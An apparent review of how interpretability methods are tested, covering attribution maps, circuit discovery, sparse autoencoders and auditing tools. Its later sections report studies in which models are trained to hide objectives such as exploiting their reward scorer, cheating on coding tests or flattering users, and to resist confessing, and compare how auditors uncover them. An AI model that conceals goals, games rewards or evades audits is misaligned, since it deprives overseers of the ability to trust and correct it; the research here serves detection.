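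| | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Defective classifier, no warning | Defective classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues wanted people to reject the defective classifier. Without a warning about what might be wrong, none of the explanations led them to do so. With the warning, only TCAV did. People who had the warning and a heatmap still gave the defective classifier a 3.

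The heatmaps may still have made people slightly more suspicious of the defective classifier, though not enough to keep it out of use. With or without a warning, people who saw heatmaps gave the non-defective classifier a median rating one point higher than the defective one, while people who saw only predictions did not. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by using a program instead of a person to read the maps. They trained 100 networks on images in which one class had an artefact and 100 on clean images. They then trained a classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind to tell from a single map which kind had produced it, and tested it on maps from the other 60 networks. An accuracy of 50% would mean the maps contained no usable information.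 With Integrated Gradients, the classifier reached 72% to 83% on simple flat shapes, depending on the artefact, and 99% to 100% on coloured three-dimensional scenes.

It succeeded even on images that had no artefact and came from classes never paired with one, with an accuracy of 59% to 69% on the flat shapes and at least 98% on the scenes. A person sees nothing suspicious in these maps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a good deal of information that people can't perceive, and suggest that researchers look for ways to extract it.

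That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that heatmaps can expose an unknown artefact. The classifier had learned from the maps of 70 networks that relied on the same artefact, and nobody could collect such maps for an artefact they don't know about. It may also have detected something other than the artefact's influence. Cardozo and colleagues simulated an ideal heatmap that highlights the artefact if the network uses it and the shape if not. On clean images from the other classes, this ideal map looks the same for both kinds of network, so the classifier could only guess. It identified the networks more accurately from the real maps than from the ideal ones, so it must have picked up some side effect of the training. A more informative experiment would train the classifier on some artefacts and test it on others.

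### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot reveal

People also use attributions to judge what would happen if a feature changed. A loan applicant, for example, might want to know whether a higher credit score would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't answer such questions reliably. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

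The problem already appears with one feature. Let the input be $x=1$ and the baseline 0, and compare two models:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}4x & \text{if } x\le \tfrac12\\ 3-2x & \text{if } x\ge \tfrac12\end{cases}$$

The first model, $f$, rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. The second, $g$, climbs to 2 at the midpoint and falls back to 1. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for both models. Integrated Gradients gives this score for $g$ by averaging the slopes along the way, $\tfrac12\cdot 4+\tfrac12\cdot(-2)=1$. But near the input, $f$ is rising and $g$ is falling, so slightly reducing the feature would lower the output of $f$ and raise the output of $g$.

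A score of zero is no more informative. A model whose output rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0 at $x=1$ gets a score of zero, even though its output is changing steeply at that input.

The general proof uses the same trick. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that depends on a single feature, behaves that way near the input, and bends farther away so that the difference from the baseline equals the score. Neural networks are flexible enough to take such shapes, so any score is compatible with any local behaviour.

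Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of a user who applies some rule to the score to decide, say, whether the output is rising or falling. Let the *sensitivity* be the rule's chance of being right about the falling model on which it does worst, and the *specificity* its chance of being right about the rising model on which it does worst. Then for every possible rule,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

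A coin toss is right half the time about both falling and rising models. A rule that is right at least 90% of the time about every falling model must be wrong at least 90% of the time about some rising model.

This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might behave better. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues consider a very simple family of models, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, and show that under mild conditions the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction of change in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests of whether increasing a feature raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better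 on tables of numbers, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results are weak evidence about heatmaps as people normally read them, because each feature was a single pixel and people look at regions.

The theorem leaves several possibilities open. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and the plain gradient answers questions about small enough changes. The result also may not hold under stronger assumptions about the model, if those can be justified. Finally, the theorem concerns behaviour near the input, whereas SHAP compares the input with a baseline that may be far away. Adding a watermark to an image isn't a small change, which may be why SHAP did best at finding planted marks but was close to guessing here.

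Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to run the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose its output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. To find out whether the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature changes by up to $\delta$, a developer can try $n$ random values in that range. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

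$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs are enough for 92%. A similar guarantee for ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The developer also has to know which pixels to vary, which is what the heatmap was supposed to show.

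## Do circuits and sparse autoencoders recover known mechanisms?

Researchers also test circuits and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on networks or artificial activity whose contents they already know. The better circuit methods do well on these tests and SAEs have done worse, though the circuit methods' results shift with small choices in the analysis.

### Finding a circuit and scoring it

Researchers look for a circuit by treating the network as a graph, in which edges carry information between components. GPT-2 small, an old language model used in many of these studies, has 144 attention heads and 12 other components that work on each word position separately. *Explanation Multiplicity* counts 32,491 edges between them. A standard exercise is to find the edges that let the model continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

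To test one edge, a researcher runs the model on the original sentence but gives the edge the value it has on a corrupted sentence with three unrelated names. This is called patching, and it is the kind of swap used in interchange intervention training. If the swap makes "Mary" less likely relative to "John", the edge matters. Patching is one form of ablation, which means overwriting part of a network's activity. Other forms overwrite it with zeros or with its average over many sentences.

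ACDC, a widely used search method, works backwards from the output, ablates one edge at a time and drops the edges that make little difference. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that removes as much of the network as possible while preserving its output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing thousands of edges separately by estimating each effect from a gradient. If an edge carries $a$ in the original run and $a'$ in the corrupted one, and $m$ is the model's preference for the right name, then

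$$m(a')-m(a)\approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The estimate is poor when $m$ changes nonlinearly, so a variant averages the gradient over several steps between the two runs, as in Integrated Gradients.

If the true circuit is known, a method can be scored on how it ranks the model's edges by importance. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

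Gupta and colleagues scored five methods this way on the 16 main transformers in INTERPBENCH, their collection of networks with known circuits. ACDC did best. EAP with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from it, subnetwork probing on edges was a close third, and plain EAP did poorly. Subnetwork probing on whole components was clearly worse than ACDC, although an earlier comparison had found the two about equal. That comparison relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be wrong. On one INTERPBENCH network, though, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC.

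### Ordinary models have no answer key

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is still no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore score a circuit on ordinary models by how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces. They ablate everything outside the circuit $C$ and compute its faithfulness,

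$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone has the same preference between the two answers as the full model. A big enough circuit will always get there, so they measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute the average distance from 1. They also trained one network with a known circuit for the task with the names, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of score.

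| Method (name task) | Known circuit: ranking score, higher is better | GPT-2 small: distance from 1, lower is better | Qwen-2.5: distance from 1, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
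| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

EAP with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across all tasks and ordinary models. But the two kinds of score don't agree well. For example, information flow routes, which uses no ablation and only checks how similar one component's output is to another's input, found the known circuit as well as the top method did. Yet it was hardly better than random on Qwen.

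Exact patching was almost perfect on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on few examples because it is slow, and they suspect that they used too few. They also point out that it tests each edge alone, so if two edges do the same job, as the timestamp and the tumour do in the toy classifier, removing either one changes nothing. One planted circuit is limited evidence, but these results give little reason to treat a good faithfulness score as proof that a method has found the true circuit.

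The tie between ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients may not hold in ordinary models either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the two methods on four language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits found by EAP with integrated gradients kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79% to 99%.

### The score depends on the ablation

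Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the best-known circuit, which another team had worked out by hand for the name task in GPT-2 small. That team replaced everything outside the circuit with average activity and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Ablating edges instead of whole components pushed the median recovery well above 100%. Patching in values from single corrupted sentences lowered it, as did ablating at every word position instead of only those the circuit leaves out. Some combinations of methods gave a negative recovery, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

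The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the average preferences gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. The original team used the first method. The second also gives substantially higher scores on the real sentences. On a few individual sentences, the score reached tens of thousands of percent.

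The choice of ablation can also change which edges correctly count as part of the circuit, even in a network compiled from a program. In the Tracr network that computes the share of x's so far, the attention head uses only the letters' positions from one of its incoming edges. Positions are the same in every text, so patching in the edge's value from another text changes nothing, and the edge is counted as outside the circuit. Setting the edge to zero removes the positions the head uses, so under that ablation the edge is counted as part of the circuit.

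Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC in 2023, tested three patching-based methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and used the circuit that matches patching as the ground truth instead. All three methods then perfectly recovered the circuits of two compiled networks.

They conclude that the best circuit for a task depends on the ablation method. Researchers should replace activations with their averages to study how GPT-2 picks the right name, given that a name comes next, or with zeros if they also want to study how the model predicts that a name comes next. This seems reasonable, but it makes a faithfulness score nearly uninformative unless the ablation method is reported with it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit, reports circuits that score a perfect 1.00 under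 patching but only 0.24 to 0.35 when everything outside them is set to zero.

Researchers who use the same ablation can still find different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* compared 7,561 analyses of GPT-2 small on the name task, each with a different but defensible combination of settings. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The most common conclusion, reached in 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is mainly in the early layers, followed by the late layers at 28%. Pairs of analyses reached different conclusions 73% of the time, and 59% of the time when they used the same measure of success. Among circuits of equal size, however, conclusions differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the circuits weren't arbitrary.

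Seemingly incidental changes have similar effects. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC returns different circuits if it visits the attention heads within a layer in a different order, and that EAP does so if the sentences contain different names. Better approximations help somewhat. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a version of EAP whose circuits are at least as stable, and often more stable, when researchers resample the data. But *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that an edge's importance varies between inputs even when researchers calculate it exactly. The paper does not rule out that circuits have a stable core, which comparisons would miss because they count every edge equally.

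### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs rest on a hypothesis called superposition. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activity and letting the directions overlap slightly. An SAE is meant to recover these directions. From the activity $a$, its encoder computes how active each feature in the dictionary is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions to give the reconstruction $\hat a$:

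$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b.$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ detects one feature, and the corresponding column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are learned constants, and $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero.

The original design penalizes total activity, which keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. TopK SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the strongest responses for each input, and BatchTopK SAEs keep the strongest across a whole batch of inputs. JumpReLU SAEs learn the threshold below which a response becomes zero. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the activity using only the first part of the dictionary, so general features tend to collect there.

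Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can instead train an SAE on artificial activations, each made by adding up a few directions they chose. They can then check whether the decoder's columns point along those directions and whether each SAE feature is active exactly when its direction is in the sum.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. A few features are common and most are rare. Many belong to trees, where a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The benchmark gives the SAEs only 4,096 entries because SAEs for real models probably always have fewer entries than the model has features. It therefore scores each entry on how well its activity matches that of the closest true feature, using F1, which combines the share of the entry's activations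 that are correct with the share of the feature's activations that the entry catches. The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88 out of 1. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the data contained information that the SAEs missed.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active features one at a time, reconstructed the activity best but matched the true features poorly. Fitting the features into fewer dimensions improved these SAEs' reconstruction further but made the match worse.

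### Why good reconstruction doesn't mean recovered features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a task that was easier in several respects. Its 3,200 features occurred independently, and each SAE had the correct dictionary size and number of active features. In the more realistic version, some features were far more frequent than others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance in the activity, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK SAEs recovered 43%. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

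Part of this gap arises because some features are much more common than others. With the frequencies in the realistic version, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can score well while missing nearly all the other features.

That can't explain the result for equally frequent features, where the size of the dictionary probably matters more. The activity had only 100 dimensions, so twenty directions chosen at random would capture at most about a fifth of a typical vector. But an encoder that can choose its twenty from 3,200 will usually find a combination fairly close to the vector, even if none of the directions is a true feature.

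When features are related, the training objective can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1, and "dog" is active only when "animal" is. The activity is then $u+v$ for a dog and $u$ for any other animal. The true dictionary, $u$ and $v$, reconstructs both perfectly, with a total activity of 2 for a dog. A dictionary containing $u$ and $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ also reconstructs both perfectly, but it represents a dog with a single feature whose activity is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The penalty on total activity therefore favours the second dictionary, in which $u$ is inactive for every dog even though a reader might label it "animal".

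### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues studied real activity from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, where there are no known features to check against. They built SAEs that couldn't learn properly and checked whether the usual tests would detect the problem. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and stayed fixed during training, and in another, the encoder's directions were. In the third, the decoder's directions could change, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points had to stay at 0.8 or more.

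The test of interpretability has one language model label a feature and another predict from the label which of 100 texts activate it. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and the best random version 0.87, with about 0.5 expected from guessing. *Sparse probing* tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as a programming language. The trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the best random version 0.69, again with 0.5 expected from guessing. *Causal editing* changes features so that the model places Paris in Japan, for instance, but still gives French as the language spoken there. The trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the best random version 0.73.

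These figures take the best random version for each test, and the 0.73 for editing comes from a version that wasn't fully random. Its decoder directions could still move, as long as each kept a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. If $r$ is that starting point and $g$ is a true feature perpendicular to it, then $0.8r+0.6g$ is within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to the true feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Fixed random directions are a cleaner comparison. They scored 0.69 on probing but only about 0.55 on editing, so good editing does seem to require some learning. This form of probing hardly does, because in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

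Across models, layers and random versions, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the random ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs".

### Which tests track true quality

Chanin (2026) audited SAE benchmarks in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activity from SynthSAEBench, built a perfect one from the true directions, and compared each SAE's benchmark scores with how well it matched the known features.

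Sparse probing worked reasonably well. On tasks involving features that the SAEs could be expected to learn, its scores had a rank correlation of between 0.48 and 0.87 with the quality of the directions. Two other common tests failed. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the SAE features linked to gender. It ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the features for one class, such as a profession, leaves recognition of other classes intact. At its standard setting, its scores were uncorrelated with the quality of the directions. On real activity from Gemma, scores on both tests fell as training progressed when the tests switched off 500 features at a time.

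The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even it had trouble distinguishing variants of the same architecture.

The audit also affects how to read the random baselines. Chanin couldn't check the interpretability or editing tests against known features, because artificial features have no meaning to put into words and there is no language model to edit, so nobody knows whether those tests track true quality. The ordinary single-feature version of sparse probing is noisy. On the SAE he examined most closely, two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 before he would trust the difference, and the gap between trained and random SAEs was 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three training runs, which makes smaller gaps detectable, but the test still has limited ability to distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one.

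### The case for sparse autoencoders

SAEs may do better on real activity than on artificial activity, which may lack structure that real networks have. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some real features may not be straight directions, that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that there may be phenomena no one has thought to simulate. They still consider failure on their data informative, because they built the data to satisfy the assumption SAEs depend on, that features are directions. Korznikov and colleagues add that more realistic data would only make the task harder.

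That last claim is plausible but unproven, like the similar claim about planted circuits. Results can differ greatly between artificial data and real activity. TopK recovered almost every feature in the simplest artificial data, but on real activity its random versions were competitive with the trained one, as they were for other architectures. However, SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from real models, including the strong probing results of Matryoshka SAEs despite their poor reconstruction.

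Another defence is that features may be meaningful in groups even if single features aren't. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and adjust features one at a time, and that random versions were still only 3% to 8% behind when probing used the five best features. But in five of their six comparisons, the trained SAE's lead over the best random version was larger with five features than with one, which slightly supports the defence. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

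SAEs could also be useful without recovering every feature, because fixing one behaviour requires only the features involved in it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes how the developers of Sieve, a set of SAEs trained on computer code, corrected a model's handling of regular expressions (patterns for searching text) by adjusting related features. The same paper warns that such features may not transfer. One study found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations that did not work on ordinary web text.

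Showing that SAEs are useful requires comparing them with simpler tools, and they did badly in one such comparison. Mueller and colleagues looked for where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They swapped the candidate features between two questions and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. Swapping features from published SAEs worked 54% of the time in Gemma-2 and 55% in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers. Swapping individual neurons, selected by the same procedure, worked 63% and 69% of the time. For the digit carried in two-digit addition, neurons and SAE features did about equally well in Gemma-2, and neurons did better in Llama-3.1.

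## Does reading a model's internals predict behaviour better than watching the model?

Comparing sparse autoencoders with neurons can show which internal tool is better, but not whether an auditor needs either. Both are *white-box* tools, which read a model's weights, gradients or internal activity. *Black-box* methods use only inputs and outputs, so anyone who can question a model can use them. A white-box tool is worth the extra effort only if it reveals something that questioning the model would not.

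Many evaluations don't check this. Zhong and colleagues use the term *elicitation confounder* for the mistake of crediting a tool with reading the model's internals when better prompts would have elicited the same information. For example, in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to be sceptical of laws regulating AI and to conceal this, then had a second model investigate it. The investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat and in 8 using an SAE, but in 15 using a black-box tool that makes the first model continue from opening words written by a third model.

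### Models that explain themselves truly, falsely or not at all

Zhong and colleagues built *Pando* to remove this confounder by controlling what models reveal about themselves. Each of its 720 language models follows a hidden decision tree over ten fields. The models cover three scenarios (buying a car, choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy), four sizes of tree and three kinds of training in self-explanation, with 20 models for each combination. Some models learned to follow each answer with a true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Others learned to give reasons from a second tree that uses none of the same fields. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

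Each predicting agent then sees ten random cases with the model's answers, and some agents also see one tool's output on those cases. GPT-5.1 infers a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to the remaining 90 cases. One black-box agent also sees the model's own reasons, which the researchers obtain by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answers, with margins of error of about two points.

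| Information given to the agent | Models with no explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
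| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The gradient measures how sensitive the model's preference for "yes" over "no" is to each word. Relevance patching is a variant that passes these scores back through the network by modified rules. A model's own explanation, when truthful, was more useful than any white-box tool, but relevance patching was the most useful addition when the model gave false reasons or none. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing never raised accuracy by more than half a point.

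Relevance patching helped most when information was scarce. With three examples instead of ten, it added about 10 points for models that gave false reasons or none. It also helped identify the right fields more than its accuracy suggests. For models with no explanation, it raised the F1 score for naming the fields in the tree from 61.6% to 78.4%. But an agent that knows the fields still has to find the thresholds, and a tree with four fields has 15 branching points. On those trees, accuracy was only 60.8% with relevance patching and 57.2% without it.

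Another of Zhong and colleagues' baselines makes these gains less impressive. A simple program generated decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and combined their predictions for each new case by voting. Without any access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1% on models with no explanation and 78.5% on models with false explanations, where relevance patching scored almost the same. The program had an advantage because it was designed for rules that were decision trees. Still, GPT-5.1 evidently failed to use some of the information in the examples, and relevance patching may have helped partly by making up for this.

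### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the value of a white-box tool. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Call the best accuracy that any predictor could reach from $D$, $V$ and $X$ alone $A_0$, and the best it could reach with $W$ as well $A_1$. The gain from the tool can't be negative, because an ideal predictor could ignore the tool, and it has an upper limit:

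$$A_1-A_0\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows everything else. If the output contains nothing new about the answer, both $I$ and the gain are zero.

To prove this, let $Z$ stand for $(D,V,X)$ and let $\eta$ be the probability of "yes" given what the predictor knows. The best guess is right with probability $\tfrac12+|\eta-\tfrac12|$, so a tool can improve accuracy only by moving $\eta$. The gain is therefore at most the average size of that movement, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the movement:

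$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\eta(Z,W)-\eta(Z)\big|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid Z)}.$$

The bound is informative mainly when $I$ is zero or very small. A gain of five points requires an $I$ of only $2\times0.05^2=0.005$, while complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer is 0.69 on the same scale. Like Guo and colleagues' result about ideal reasoners, the bound doesn't rule out that a tool could help a real predictor even if it adds no new information. None of the agents in the table had both a white-box tool and the model's own reasons, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a tool adds to a true explanation.

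### What gradients measure and other tools miss

To find out why only gradients helped, Zhong and colleagues examined 80 of the car-buying models. They used each tool to score the importance of five of the fields, then asked what explained the differences between the scores. A tool might always score some fields higher than others, whatever the rule. Scores might also depend on a field's value, such as whether the car is black or white. An auditor wants a score that depends on whether the model's rule uses the field. The table shows the share of variation that each factor explains. The second and third columns show what each factor adds to the ones before it.

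| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SAE features selected by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The logit lens mostly reflects which field it is reading. It may give "brand" a high score because the text is about cars, even if the model ignores the brand when it decides. A gradient measures how the decision would respond to a change in the words, which comes much closer to showing whether the model uses the brand. This result fits Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, in which plain gradients sometimes did well on tables of numbers but not on images, since Pando's inputs are tables written out as sentences.

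The comparison isn't entirely fair to SAEs, because an SAE feature counted towards a field only if its label mentioned that field, so the score would have left out any useful feature with a poor label. Wang and colleagues found that the way the Pando models were trained also damaged them and made the logit lens look worse. But processing the same signals better made little difference. Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent try 78 ways to improve the predictor over about 25 hours. The best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points, and the agent found no useful new signal in SAE features, attention weights or hidden states.

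### Auditing games

Pando studies which inputs produce which answers. In an *auditing game*, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit the system that scored its answers in training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the objective, and SAEs were among the tools the teams used. But when teams combine several tools, the results don't show what each one contributed, and people can't repeat a game once they know the hidden behaviour.

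AuditBench replaces the human teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start each investigation afresh. Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and writing code that cheats on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or a stricter method that also penalised confessions. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool, and it succeeds if any of its ten final guesses is right.

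The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box one called text completion. This tool removes the chat format and has the model continue plain text, with another language model supplying varied openings. Two other black-box tools with similar help reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write the openings itself, none of the three beat ordinary chat.

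White-box tools helped only on some models. The five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that were trained on conversations and had the milder training. They lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models that had the stricter training.

A tool can mislead the agent. One of the five tools adds a vector to the model's activity that is supposed to make it more honest. With the vector added, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Agents also fail to use good evidence. For a model that cheats on coding tests, the SAE found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent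 gap*. Because of this gap, a null result in such a game doesn't prove that the tool's output contained nothing useful.

Zhong and colleagues object that AuditBench doesn't limit black-box questions or control what models say about themselves, so it can't isolate what the internals contribute. The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure that contribution, but it matters less to an auditor who just wants to find the behaviour. The greater worry for that auditor is that text completion may have succeeded because of how the models were trained. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, probably because these models tend to reproduce such documents when they continue plain text. It helped much less on models trained on conversations, and a deployed model may never have been trained on a description of its own bad behaviour.

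### Tools that put internal activity into words

Two newer kinds of white-box tool give their answers in ordinary sentences. An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Activation Oracles*, the question contains placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add a vector $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activity $h$, scaled to the same length:

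$$h'=h+\|h\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The oracle trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about a model's instructions, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some are requests for the words just before or after the point where the vector came from. All the training vectors come from the model before anyone plants a secret in it, but the oracle can also read vectors from altered versions of the model.

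One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Across four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat every earlier white-box method, and on three they also matched or beat the best black-box method.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also look better than it is by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and answering from that text. An auditor could then get the same information from the transcript. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem because the word isn't in the text.

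A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the other, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(z)\|_2^2 .$$

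The trained NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activity. As with SAEs, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, because training rewards any words that help the second model rebuild the vector. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might include a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check their conclusions by other means.

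The descriptions can nevertheless capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description of its activity mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words, then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activity changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Auditing agents with NLAs also found the cause of the misbehaviour in Marks and colleagues' model more often than agents with other tools, even without access to its training data.

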